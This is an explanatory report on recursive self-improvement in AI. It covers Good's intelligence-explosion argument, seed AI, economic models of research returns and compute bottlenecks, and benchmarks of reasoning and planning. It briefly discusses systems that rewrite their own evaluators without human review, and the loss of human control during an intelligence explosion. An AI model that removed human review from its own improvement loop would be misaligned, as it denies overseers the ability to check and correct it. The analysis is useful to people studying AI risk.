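# Components of recursive self-improvement in current AI systems

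## What recursive self-improvement means and which abilities it would need

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI, and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. By contrast, a compiler speeds up the programs it translates but doesn't get better at speeding up programs, so the gain comes only once. If the improvements were large enough and came quickly enough, the result could be an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

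Recursive self-improvement was a thought experiment for most of its history. AI companies now use their best models to help build the next ones, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Some observers see this as the early part of a feedback loop, while others think it is more like the switch from paper to spreadsheets. Deciding between these views requires knowing which abilities would keep such a loop going and how far current models have them. It also requires explaining why a model can excel at general reasoning and still fall short at improving AI.

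### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultra-intelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (reprinted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*). Later retellings often drop this condition.

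The argument has three premises:

- Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
- A machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities surpasses them at designing machines.
- The better machine can take the same step again, and so can its successor.

Good's ultra-intelligent machine would be better than people at design because it is defined as better at everything. His argument therefore applies only to machines that fully meet that definition. A model that outperforms most mathematicians but cannot tell which experiment deserves a month of computing time does not meet it, and the argument leaves open what happens when people use such a model to work on AI. Current systems are in roughly that position.

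Design is intellectual work, but producing an AI model also takes chips, electricity, data, and time for experiments to finish. A cleverer designer may use these resources better, but does not get more of them just by being clever.

Most of the dispute is about whether AI systems can keep improving over many generations. Each generation might find the next improvement harder because its predecessors have already made the easy ones, so the gains could shrink at each step instead of producing an explosion. Economists treat this as a question about returns to research effort, meaning how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. An older version of the doubt comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied machines that build machines in the late 1940s. As Zhang, Yuan and Zhang recount in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language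 Models* (2026), he thought that a machine below a critical size can only build something simpler than itself, while one above that size can build its equals or betters. This is only an analogy for language models, and there is no agreed measure of complexity that would show whether a model is above the threshold.

### Seed AI

Good started with a machine that was already more capable than people, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, started with a less capable one. *Seed AI*, an entry on the web forum LessWrong, credits him with the term "seed AI" and defines it as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code, perhaps starting from minimal intelligence.

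*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) divides any self-improving process into an improver and the material it works on. Human culture is only weakly self-improving. Knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, but human brains have stayed about the same. In a strongly self-improving process, changes to the material make the improver more intelligent.

He wrote that the programmers would do nearly all of the improving early on, and that recursive self-improvement would be "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". Later, the AI might take over a significant portion of the work, but overall progress would still depend almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Anthropic, gives a similar account of the company's Claude models, which could by then match or outperform skilled people at carrying out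 a well-specified experiment but lagged well behind them in choosing goals.

The idea of a program editing its own source code doesn't fit language models well. A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers set by training, and neither a person nor the model can improve it much by editing them directly. Making a much better model usually takes a new training run and all the resources a company puts into it. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) therefore treats recursive self-improvement as a property of the whole research system, including the human researchers, the computing equipment and the procedures for testing new models. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* likewise describes many specialised tools, each automating some routine part of the work, rather than one entity that modifies itself. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that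 can design and develop its successor with full autonomy. The broader usage seems better for studying components, since the self-improvement loop can become stronger while people are still part of it.

### Four things that share the name

Researchers use "self-improvement" for at least four different activities. Two terms help tell them apart. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal in steps, using tools, for example to run code. The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A person or the agent itself can change the harness without retraining the model.

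In the most modest form of self-improvement, a model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it. The gains are often small, and they are lost when the task ends. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, describes an experiment in which models from three providers went through ten rounds of self-criticism with no outside check. The amount of change in content fell by 55 percent over the rounds, so the models were increasingly rewording what they had. Adding a single verification step in the third round led them to make substantive changes again.

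A model can also train on data it generated. In the best-known method, the model writes out its reasoning on many problems, a program keeps the attempts that reach the correct answer, and the model trains on those before the cycle repeats. The gain lasts because training changes the model's weights. The method needs a source of correct answers, and a model that trains only on its own output, without new outside information, tends to degrade.

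Some agents rewrite their own harness. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps an archive of modified versions of a coding agent and tests each on programming benchmarks. The underlying model does not change. Only experiments on the modified agents can show whether a version that is better at programming is also better at producing further versions.

Finally, AI can do the research behind the next model by proposing a change to the training method, running the trial, reading the result and deciding what to try next. This ability has the broadest scope of the four because it can also be used to work on the methods behind the other three.

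Chen and colleagues classify the literature by what the system improves and how much human oversight it has. The system may improve its behaviour in use, its weights through training, the evaluator, or the research process. An evaluator is whatever decides that one version is better than another, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a second model or a human rater. With the most oversight, a person reviews every change. With less, an automatic signal selects the changes while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. With the least, the system generates, checks and applies its changes without human review.

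| What the system improves | Papers in the survey |
|---|---|
| Behaviour in use, including the harness | 393 |
| Weights, through training | 340 |
| The evaluator | 318 |
| The research process | 139 |
| Theory, limits and safety (outside the four) | 60 |

Nearly all of this work uses an automatic signal and a human auditor, the middle position on the second axis. Systems that run with no human review are rare, whatever they improve. The most consequential of these are systems that rewrite their own evaluators, because there is then no fixed standard for what counts as "better". The counts are approximate because one person did the classifying, the search favoured recent papers, and unpublished work at AI companies is missing. That last gap is serious because the most relevant research happens inside those companies.

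Running any of these loops many times does not make it recursive. Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) set out to define the field's terms. Zhang and colleagues summarise his scheme as three levels: code that changes itself without getting better; improvement within a fixed procedure, which runs into diminishing returns; and improvement of the ability to improve. They judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the third level. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that the part of the loop that makes the improvements is almost always a fixed program. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a different survey with the same main title, accept that some systems have become better at producing later updates in limited settings, but find no demonstration that the process reliably accelerates.

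### The stages of AI research and development

AI research and development is all the work that produces better AI. Toner and colleagues count collecting data, devising algorithms and training procedures, and designing chips as part of this to the extent that these improve AI. They divide the core of the work between the two main jobs at AI companies, which overlap in practice. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets.

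An invented case shows the order of the work. Suppose a team suspects that near-identical pages in its training text waste computing time.

| Stage | In the example | What it draws on most |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Deciding that duplicates deserve attention ahead of fifty other ideas | Research judgement |
| Designing an experiment | Planning two small models, one trained with the duplicates and one without, on equal compute | Reasoning, planning, some judgement |
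| Building and running it | Writing the filter, starting the runs, repairing what breaks | Programming, planning over many steps |
| Interpreting the result | Working out whether a 1 percent gain is noise, and whether it would hold in a model a thousand times larger | Reasoning, research judgement |
| Training the full model | Combining the filter with other changes in one long run | Engineering, planning, a great deal of compute and data |
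| Testing and deployment | Measuring abilities and safety, then giving the model to users and to the company's own researchers | Reasoning, judgement, time |

Research judgement, often called research taste, is skill at choosing what to investigate, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Reasoning helps at almost every stage of research but is not enough for any of them, which partly explains why strong reasoners can be weak researchers. The stages also differ in how easily the work can be checked. A program can automatically check whether code runs or whether a filter saves compute. Training on self-generated attempts succeeds most reliably on tasks like these, called verifiable tasks, but no program can check in advance whether duplicates are the right thing to study.

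People disagree about how much this gap matters. Anthropic concedes that choosing problems may matter most, but argues that paradigm-changing ideas arrive years apart and that progress in between comes mostly from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, an AI that only executes well could still speed up progress a lot. The argument is plausible, though seeing what breaks and fixing it also requires many small judgements about what to look at.

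Compute and data also limit self-improvement. Both the many small experiments and the full training run need compute. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), splits recent growth in "effective compute" into three factors. Computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a given performance requires, by about 3. Together these increase effective compute roughly tenfold a year, with wide uncertainty on each factor. The kind of research in the table directly improves algorithmic efficiency. The other two factors depend mainly on chip factories and investors, and better AI affects them slowly and indirectly.

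### A test for components

An ability is a component of recursive self-improvement if it helps produce better AI, if more of it would speed up that production, and if the better AI then has more of it.

Chip design offers a simple analogy, with better chips in place of better AI. A company uses a program to arrange the circuits on a chip, then runs the program on the resulting chips. The program contributes to better chips because a good arrangement makes a chip faster. How much a more capable program would speed up production depends on how long the other steps take. If the arrangement takes one month and manufacturing takes twelve, a program that works twice as fast saves two weeks out of thirteen months.

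Suppose the new chip is 20 percent faster. The program can then use it to try about 20 percent more arrangements in the same time, but its search method is no better. Suppose also that those extra tries make the next chip 2 percent faster than it would otherwise have been, and that the tries gained from that add 0.2 percent to the chip after. The chip's speed does feed back into chip design, but each gain is only a tenth of the one before, so the total levels off at about 22 percent.

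Burtsev expresses the general condition as a ratio, χa/σ. Here a is how much a gain in AI ability raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives the development process, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements grow from cycle to cycle if the ratio is above one and die away if it is below one, as in the chip company. Speed alone therefore doesn't show whether progress comes from a self-amplifying loop. A company that buys ten times as many chips will speed up without one, and a loop just above the threshold can be too slow at first for anyone to notice.

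AlphaEvolve, a Google system, is a real counterpart to the example. In it, a language model proposes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. The system has simplified circuits in Google's AI chips and sped up some of the calculations that AI models run on. Chen and colleagues call it the clearest existing case of AI output compounding into AI development. It passes the test of contribution. Faster chips also give AlphaEvolve's successors more attempts, but more attempts do not by themselves make the proposals better.

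In current models, reasoning, research judgement and self-replication each raise a different doubt about whether they meet the test for recursive self-improvement. Reasoning helps improve AI, and newer models generally have more of it, but it is unclear how much it speeds up the whole process. When one stage gets faster, the slower stages limit the overall pace, which engineers know as Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into this when Claude began writing most of the code and human review became a bottleneck. Better research judgement would very probably speed up the work, but it is less clear that each new model has much more of it than the last. Self-replication, in which an AI system sets up a separate working copy of itself without human help, allows more work to be done where there is compute to run the copies, but a copy is no better at improving AI than the original.

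## Theory: when partly automated research speeds itself up

A company that uses AI for part of its research will usually make progress faster. It is harder to say when that progress would speed itself up without more chips or staff. Economists have worked out conditions for this, and their models also indicate which abilities would matter most.

### Automating part of the work

Suppose AI makes a share s of the research k times faster while people do the rest at the old pace. A project that used to take one year now takes 1 − s years for the human part and s/k years for the automated part. Total speed therefore rises by a factor of 1/((1 − s) + s/k), which is Amdahl's law.

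If AI takes over 80 percent of the work and does it ten times faster, a project that would take people a year takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 years, so research goes about 3.6 times as fast. If the AI does the same tasks a hundred times faster than people, the speedup is still only 4.8. It can't exceed 5, however fast the AI is, because the human part still takes 0.2 years. Extending the tenfold gain to 90 percent of the work gives a speedup of 5.3. At this point, teaching the AI a few new tasks speeds up research more than making it ten times faster at the old ones.

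The formula assumes that a project needs every task in fixed proportions, but in real research some tasks can partly substitute for others. A team that can write code with little effort can build five versions of an idea instead of arguing about which is best, so plentiful code makes up for some missing judgement. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At zero the proportions are fixed, and at one or above the ceiling disappears. For values in between, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the ceiling as 1/(1 − s) raised to the power 1/(1 − elasticity). With 80 percent of the work automated, an elasticity of zero gives the earlier ceiling of 5, and an elasticity of 0.61 gives about 62.

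Getting near the higher ceiling takes a great deal of AI labour. In the same model, AI labour equivalent to a hundred times the human staff would speed research up about 32-fold. The value of 0.61 is also poorly supported. It comes from the research group Epoch AI's model of AI automation, and models of that type rely largely on evidence of how capital replaces labour across the economy. Nobody has measured how well one research task replaces another inside an AI company.

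### The loop once AI does all the research

Automating a fixed share of the work gives a company a one-time gain in speed. To study whether such gains can lead to further gains, economists mostly start by assuming full automation and use an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for research in general.

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work a company gets from a given stock of chips, and L be research labour. The growth rate of A is proportional to L^a × A^(−b). The exponent a measures how much extra researchers help. At a = 0.6, doubling the staff makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

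With a fixed human staff, growth slows as A rises. If AI does all the research, better software also increases the number of researchers, since the same chips can run twice as many copies of a model that needs half the computing. L then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(a − b). So growth speeds up if a is larger than b, which is the same as saying that the returns to research effort, r = a/b, exceed 1.

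If a = 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, each later doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the one before when b = 0.5, and about 11 percent more when b = 0.75.

| Doubling of efficiency | b = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | b = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 11.2 months | 13.3 months |
| Fifth | 9.1 months | 18.2 months |
| Tenth | 6.4 months | 30.6 months |
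| All ten together | 7.5 years | 16.7 years |

In this model, Good's intelligence explosion doesn't follow if r is below 1.

Even if r is too low for progress to keep accelerating, full automation could deliver many years' worth of progress before the pace fell back. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper that urges governments to prepare for one, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many AI researchers a single developer could run. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the half a million or so that a model produces on a day's worth of research. This gives about 20 million researchers, with a factor of ten of uncertainty either way, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. Even a thousandfold increase in labour would make progress about 63 times as fast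 at a = 0.6. With r at 0.8 the pace would then decline, but efficiency would have to grow about a hundredfold before the pace had fallen by half. This calculation ignores the compute that experiments need, and it assumes that expert-level AI would take no more compute to run than today's models.

### Diminishing returns and the estimates of r

In chip-making, agriculture and drug development, a steady rate of progress has required more and more researchers. The same could happen in AI, and estimates of r are meant to show whether it would happen fast enough to stop an explosion. If research labour and efficiency have both grown steadily over some period, r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour, so it can be estimated from past data.

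In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) got central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Tadepalli lists two of these alongside other published estimates, including one from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by the research organisation Forethought, and one from a 2024 survey of methods by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho.

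| Source | Field | Central value of r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one interval lies entirely above 1. The interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71, so the true value could be well below or well above 1.

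The data are also poor. Ho and Whitfill estimate the number of researchers in a field from the number of people who published papers in it, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields and most work that companies keep secret. They and most others measure how much compute it takes to train a model to a given level, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how much it takes to run one. More seriously, Chan and colleagues point out that compute grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on having more chips. If so, r would be lower than the historical figure when the stock of chips is fixed. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which pushes their figures for r down rather than up. Ho and Whitfill think the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise, and want experiments instead.

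Despite these doubts, it's useful to see what the central estimates would imply. Chan and colleagues average over Ho and Whitfill's three subfields and get a = 1.40 and b = 1.01. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 percent as long as the last, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

The value of 1.40 for a is suspicious. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas we would expect less than a doubling if researchers duplicate one another's work. With the same r but a = 0.6, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years. An estimate of r alone is therefore a poor forecast, because the ratio a/b determines only whether growth speeds up. How quickly it does so depends on the difference a − b.

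A constant r is also an assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model in which finding improvements is like picking apples, and AI can reach only up to a certain height. Agents quickly pick the apples within reach, and further searching by the same agents yields little. On one task, which was to speed up the training of a small language model, returns to spending on agents levelled off in the low thousands of dollars per run, while returns to human labour held up better. A more capable AI model might reach higher, so a loop that runs from one model to the next is still possible. But these findings suggest that running more copies of the same model is a poor substitute for a better one.

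### Compute for experiments

The equation for r leaves out experiments. Testing an idea often means training a model, and if every idea needs a test, millions of AI researchers would be waiting for the same chips.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought calculates that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress only about 30 times as fast if compute and labour are complements with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. A compute bottleneck of this strength would rule out growth that accelerates without limit, but it would still allow an intelligence explosion in which a year of progress takes 12 days.

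Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies can easily replace labour with compute, they should have increased compute per researcher more than proportionally. They did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58, well above 1. In this version of the estimate, compute would not block an intelligence explosion, and whether one occurred would again depend on whether r exceeds 1.

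The second version of the model uses the number of experiments, rather than the number of chips, as an input. It assumes that a useful experiment must be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run. Larger frontier models therefore make each experiment more expensive, and cheaper computing doesn't buy many more of them. The estimate falls to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms don't solve this problem either, because they cut the cost of the experiment and the frontier run by the same proportion.

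Both estimates rest on 27 yearly observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. But Epoch AI estimates that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. If the true ratio stayed constant, getting it wrong would not affect the second estimate, but if it changed over time, the error could be large. Calculating compute prices differently also lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold.

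The disagreement is about whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Researchers already extrapolate from small training runs with some success, and AI might learn to do it better. But when Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs in 2025, they found that much past progress came from methods that help mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this may be because companies were buying more chips every year, so they looked for methods that suited large runs. With a fixed stock of chips, companies might look for different methods, as university laboratories do now.

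### Data

Models also need training data. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028, and people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that outperform them. Some of the progress credited to algorithms may come from better data. Filtering bad pages out of a training set, for example, helps a lot the first time but much less the second time.

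The usual reply is that models can train on their own successful attempts. Much of AI research suits this method because an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. The method is less useful in biology, where checking an attempt may require a slow laboratory experiment.

AI could become very good at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at other things. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" capabilities that improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones need to improve for AI research to speed itself up. Progress could therefore accelerate in programming, mathematics and training efficiency while messier fields continue at roughly their old pace.

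### Tasks that resist automation

People will probably keep doing some of the research for a while, which limits how much automation can speed it up. That limit rises as AI takes over more of the work. Even with no substitution between tasks, the maximum speedup is 5 times when AI does 80 percent of the work and 20 times when it does 95 percent. If the human share shrinks fast enough, the remaining tasks never hold progress back for long.

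Tadepalli turns this into a condition for an explosion without full automation. AI has to take over more tasks, or the tasks left to humans become the bottleneck. It also has to run on less compute, because otherwise a fixed stock of chips would spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and the lower of the two determines the outcome. The central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for running on less compute.

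Both values exceeded 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion. The more stable result is that making systems cheaper to run was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the simulations.

That result depends on how the model measures the automation of tasks. It uses the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model has a 50 percent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The evaluation organisation METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that an AI model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, so each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining work.

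This assumption is hard to reconcile with research judgement. An experienced researcher may need five minutes to see that an idea isn't worth a month of computing, and the assumption implies that this decision was automated long before models reached a horizon of several hours. If short but difficult judgements are the last tasks to be automated, the estimate of 3.45 is too high, and the human part of the work could be the real constraint.

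Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven progress to produce growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two computations that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at making only one of them more efficient. Total compute falls quickly at first but can never fall by more than half. The loop looks strong enough to sustain itself if measured during the spurt, but then it stalls until AI can also improve the other computation. Methods with a natural limit behave similarly. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

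### Long training runs and the shape of growth

The largest training runs take three months or more, and a successor can't help with research until it has been trained. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so companies could progressively shorten them. Companies can also keep improving an existing model without training a new one from the start. But the more a company uses a gain in training efficiency to finish sooner, the less it can use that gain to train a better model.

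Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the time one trip around the loop takes, which he calls the generation time, matters more than the usual equations suggest. Those equations treat improvement as continuous, with each small gain feeding back into research immediately. When r is above 1, they predict infinite efficiency at a finite date. In the earlier example with r = 1.2, that date is about 15 years after the start.

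Real improvements come in steps. If each generation takes at least three months, there are at most four a year, and four finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. Infinite growth by a fixed date requires generation times that shrink towards zero, as in an infinite series of generations lasting two years, one year, six months and so on, which would fit into four years. Ord doubts that this is achievable, since every way of improving AI seems to have some minimum duration.

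He finds a different course more plausible:

- At first, people set the pace and AI improves exponentially, by a roughly constant percentage each year.
- As AI takes over the research, generation times fall and the yearly percentage rises.
- Generation times then reach their minimum, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
- Finally progress levels off as it approaches some limit of the hardware, the algorithms or the data.

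Progress keeps speeding up only in the second of these phases, but even a one-time speedup is enough to be dangerous. If research ran ten times as fast from some date on, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

Ord also concludes that measurements over a limited period can't settle whether growth will explode, because that depends on the whole future path of the loop. A value of r above 1 today is some evidence that acceleration will continue, and a value below 1 is some evidence against it, but r could change as the easy improvements run out or new tasks become automatable.

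### How strong the loop is now

The condition r > 1 applies after full automation, which hasn't happened. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the present, partly human loop is strong enough to sustain an acceleration with no growth in staff or compute. They multiply three quantities:

- how much a given increase in research effort improves algorithms, allowing for ideas getting harder to find;
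- how much better algorithms raise the capability of AI;
- how much more capable AI increases research effort.

If the product exceeds 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one. The first quantity is estimated at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is estimated at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The third would then have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model one point higher on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

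There is almost no direct evidence on this third quantity, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough upper estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI had no effect on productivity at the time of the older model and had quadrupled it by the time of the newer one, productivity rose about 9 percent per point. For the average gain per point to reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold over the same period. The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic staff judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high.

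So the loop was probably not self-sustaining over that period. But 9 percent is an average, and the effect of each additional point seems to have grown, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold than the average suggests. The threshold is also uncertain, because published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to tenfold a year. At the upper end, the threshold would be about half as high.

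### Loops through hardware and revenue

The analysis so far assumes a fixed number of chips. In reality, more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips to help train the next model. AI can also help design better chips, as AlphaEvolve has done at Google.

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model connected feedback loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They record in a table how strongly each stock, such as software or hardware, speeds up the growth of every other, and use it to calculate the network's overall strength. Growth accelerates if that number exceeds 1, so loops that are too weak to accelerate growth alone can do so together. In a simplified version by Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths add up. A software loop of 0.7 falls short alone, but loops through revenue and compute add 0.4, bringing the total to 1.1.

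Combining the software and hardware feedback loops makes an eventual acceleration easier to reach, even if some tasks still can't be automated, but it doesn't make a sudden one much more likely. A company can start using better software within days, while a chip factory takes years to build, so the slower steps limit how fast the combined loop can run.

### What makes a component valuable

In all of these models, the scarcest input largely determines how fast research goes, and strong ability in other areas may add little. For example, a hypothetical company might spend 40 percent of its research time on programming, 30 percent waiting for experiments, and 30 percent choosing questions and interpreting results. An AI that made programming instantaneous would speed up its research by a factor of 1.7. Anthropic's models can therefore write most of Anthropic's code without making its research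 several times as fast.

Suppose the company's AI also acquires better research judgement, which halves the time spent choosing and interpreting experiments. The waiting time halves too, because the company runs fewer pointless experiments. This improvement speeds up research more when programming is instantaneous. It doubles the speed, whereas it would make research only 1.4 times as fast if programming still took its original 40 percent of the time.

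Better judgement could also ease the compute constraint if it includes knowing which results from small models will hold in large ones. Extra reasoning ability helps to the extent that it improves that judgement, and much less if it only speeds up work that was already fast. Self-replication stops helping once all the existing copies are waiting for experiments, because another copy would only occupy chips that an experiment could have used.

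## Tests of general reasoning and planning

The best models of late 2026 reason well enough to settle famous open problems, and they can finish programming projects that would take a skilled person about a week. AI research needs both abilities. But most tests of these abilities use fixed problems whose answers are checked automatically, and much of AI research doesn't involve problems of that kind.

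### Mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem that no earlier model had. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish very good models from better ones.

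Models have also helped solve open problems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

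A proof of that length shows that a model can keep a long argument consistent, at least when a program checks each line. But mathematicians had chosen the problem long before, and Lean can immediately check whether a step is valid. Researchers have no such checker for whether a new training method will work, and the only convincing test may be an expensive training run.

Model rankings in mathematics and software engineering also differ somewhat. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Astra leads overall with 166 points against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and its 170 in mathematics is a record. Fable 5.1 scores higher in software engineering, with 167 against Astra's 164. Both gaps between the two models are small.

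### Whether the new algorithms make training cheaper

Some of the 2026 results are algorithms, and a faster algorithm could in principle make AI cheaper to train. The best-known example computes the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method needs about n log n steps for n data points. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method that needs very slightly fewer steps, which Scott Aaronson discusses in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November the company proved that the minimum, in a standard model of computation, is about n times the square root of log n, a proof Andreas Maier covers in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026).

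The other case is the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds this tree without using randomness, in time proportional to the size of the network. They credited the main ideas to OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, as Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

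Neither result is likely to noticeably reduce the compute needed for training. Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, and the usual designs use no spanning trees and few if any Fourier transforms.

Even a program that relies on Fourier transforms might not run faster. A bound like n log n describes how the work grows as n becomes very large, and it ignores constant factors. Suppose the old method takes n log n steps and the new one takes c × n × √(log n), where c accounts for its more complicated steps. The new method is faster only if √(log n) is larger than c. For a million data points, log n (in base 2) is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the new method is slower if c is 5. If c is 10, it is faster only when n exceeds 2 to the power of 100, which is more data than any computer can hold. Chips also spend much of their time moving numbers in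 and out of memory, which the step count leaves out.

The possible improvement was even smaller for spanning trees, because the best earlier method of this kind was already within a factor of about four of linear time for any network that could exist in practice.

AlphaEvolve reduced the cost of running Google's models because its evaluator measured speed on real hardware and it was applied to calculations that the company runs all the time. Much the same ability to invent algorithms can help AI development a lot or a little, depending on what people use it to optimize.

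### How a time horizon is measured

Planning is harder to test than reasoning, because a plan can fail at any point between the first step and the last. The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon. The procedure has changed little since METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced it in 2025, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it in detail:

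1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
3. The model attempts each task six times as an agent with tools.
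4. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100 percent on short tasks towards zero on long ones.
5. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon is read off in the same way.

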